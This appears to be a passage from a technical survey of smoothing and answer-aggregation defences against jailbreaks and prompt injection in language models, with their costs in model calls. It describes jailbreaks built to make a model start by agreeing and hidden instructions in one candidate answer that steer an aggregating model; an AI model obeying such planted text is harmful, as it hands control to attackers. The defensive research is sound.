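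In tasks such as mathematics problems, several agents can vote without a judge because their answers are easy to count. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) finds that extra agents raise accuracy but don't close the gap in robustness. This is expected if all the agents read the same altered question.

### Answers that can't be counted

Voting works only when some answers repeat. Short answers often do, but two good 300-word explanations almost never match word for word, so ten draws would usually give ten different answers. Grouping answers by meaning would help, but the result would then depend on the model that does the grouping.

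A median needs either an order or a distance, and text has no natural version of either. *Center Smoothing* (2021) uses only a distance, for outputs such as images. It measures how far each sampled output is from the others and picks the one with the smallest median distance. The result is always one of the model's own outputs, so for text this would avoid combining parts of incompatible answers. But a useful distance between texts is hard to define. For example, "Take the tablets with food" and "Don't take the tablets with food" differ by only one word but give opposite instructions.

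Another approach is to turn texts into numbers, combine those, and turn the result back into text. *PRA-RAG* does this with retrieved passages. When the answering model's internal numbers aren't available, a second model produces the numbers and writes the combined passage. The guarantee for the numbers then doesn't automatically cover the words, because a small numerical error could change a name or a date in the final text.

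Combining predictions one word at a time avoids comparing whole answers. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) makes several noisy copies of the model's numerical representation of the prompt and combines their predictions for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. All the copies then continue from the chosen token, so the text stays coherent. The method does this only for the start of the answer, which matters most for jailbreaks because many attacks are designed to make the model begin by agreeing. The model generates the rest normally, without the protection of the noisy copies. RobustRAG also combines next-word predictions, but from separate passages instead of noisy copies of one prompt.

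A language model can also read all the candidate answers and write a final one, as in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025). This works for any kind of text and can combine good points from several answers. But the method is meant to improve accuracy, and it doesn't limit how much one candidate can influence the result. If an attacker hides instructions in one answer, the model that combines the answers will read them. In the worst case, an attacker who controls one candidate can control the result, as with a mean of logits.

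### The cost in model calls

Purifying one of the photographs with DC-4 takes 1.4 seconds per draw, so a vote over 20 draws takes about 28 seconds if they run one after another. An older version of the purifier, with 200 denoising steps, would need 21 minutes. Averaging four DC-4 draws on a shop page takes about four seconds.

Text defences multiply the calls to the language model. SmoothLLM calls it once per copy, and a judge that is also a language model adds another call per copy. Semantic smoothing needs a further call to rewrite each copy, which makes 30 calls for ten copies. Lin, Niu and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds per prompt without a defence, 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten. In their test against one non-adaptive attack, two copies did almost as well as ten, with at most 1.0% of attacks succeeding compared with at most 0.8%.

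The review *SoK* (2025) recommends judging a defence by the attacks it stops, the delay it adds and its effect on harmless requests. Delay matters especially for agents, because they call a model many times to finish one task. An agent that normally makes 50 calls would make 500 if it voted over ten answers at every step, not counting any rewriting or judging.
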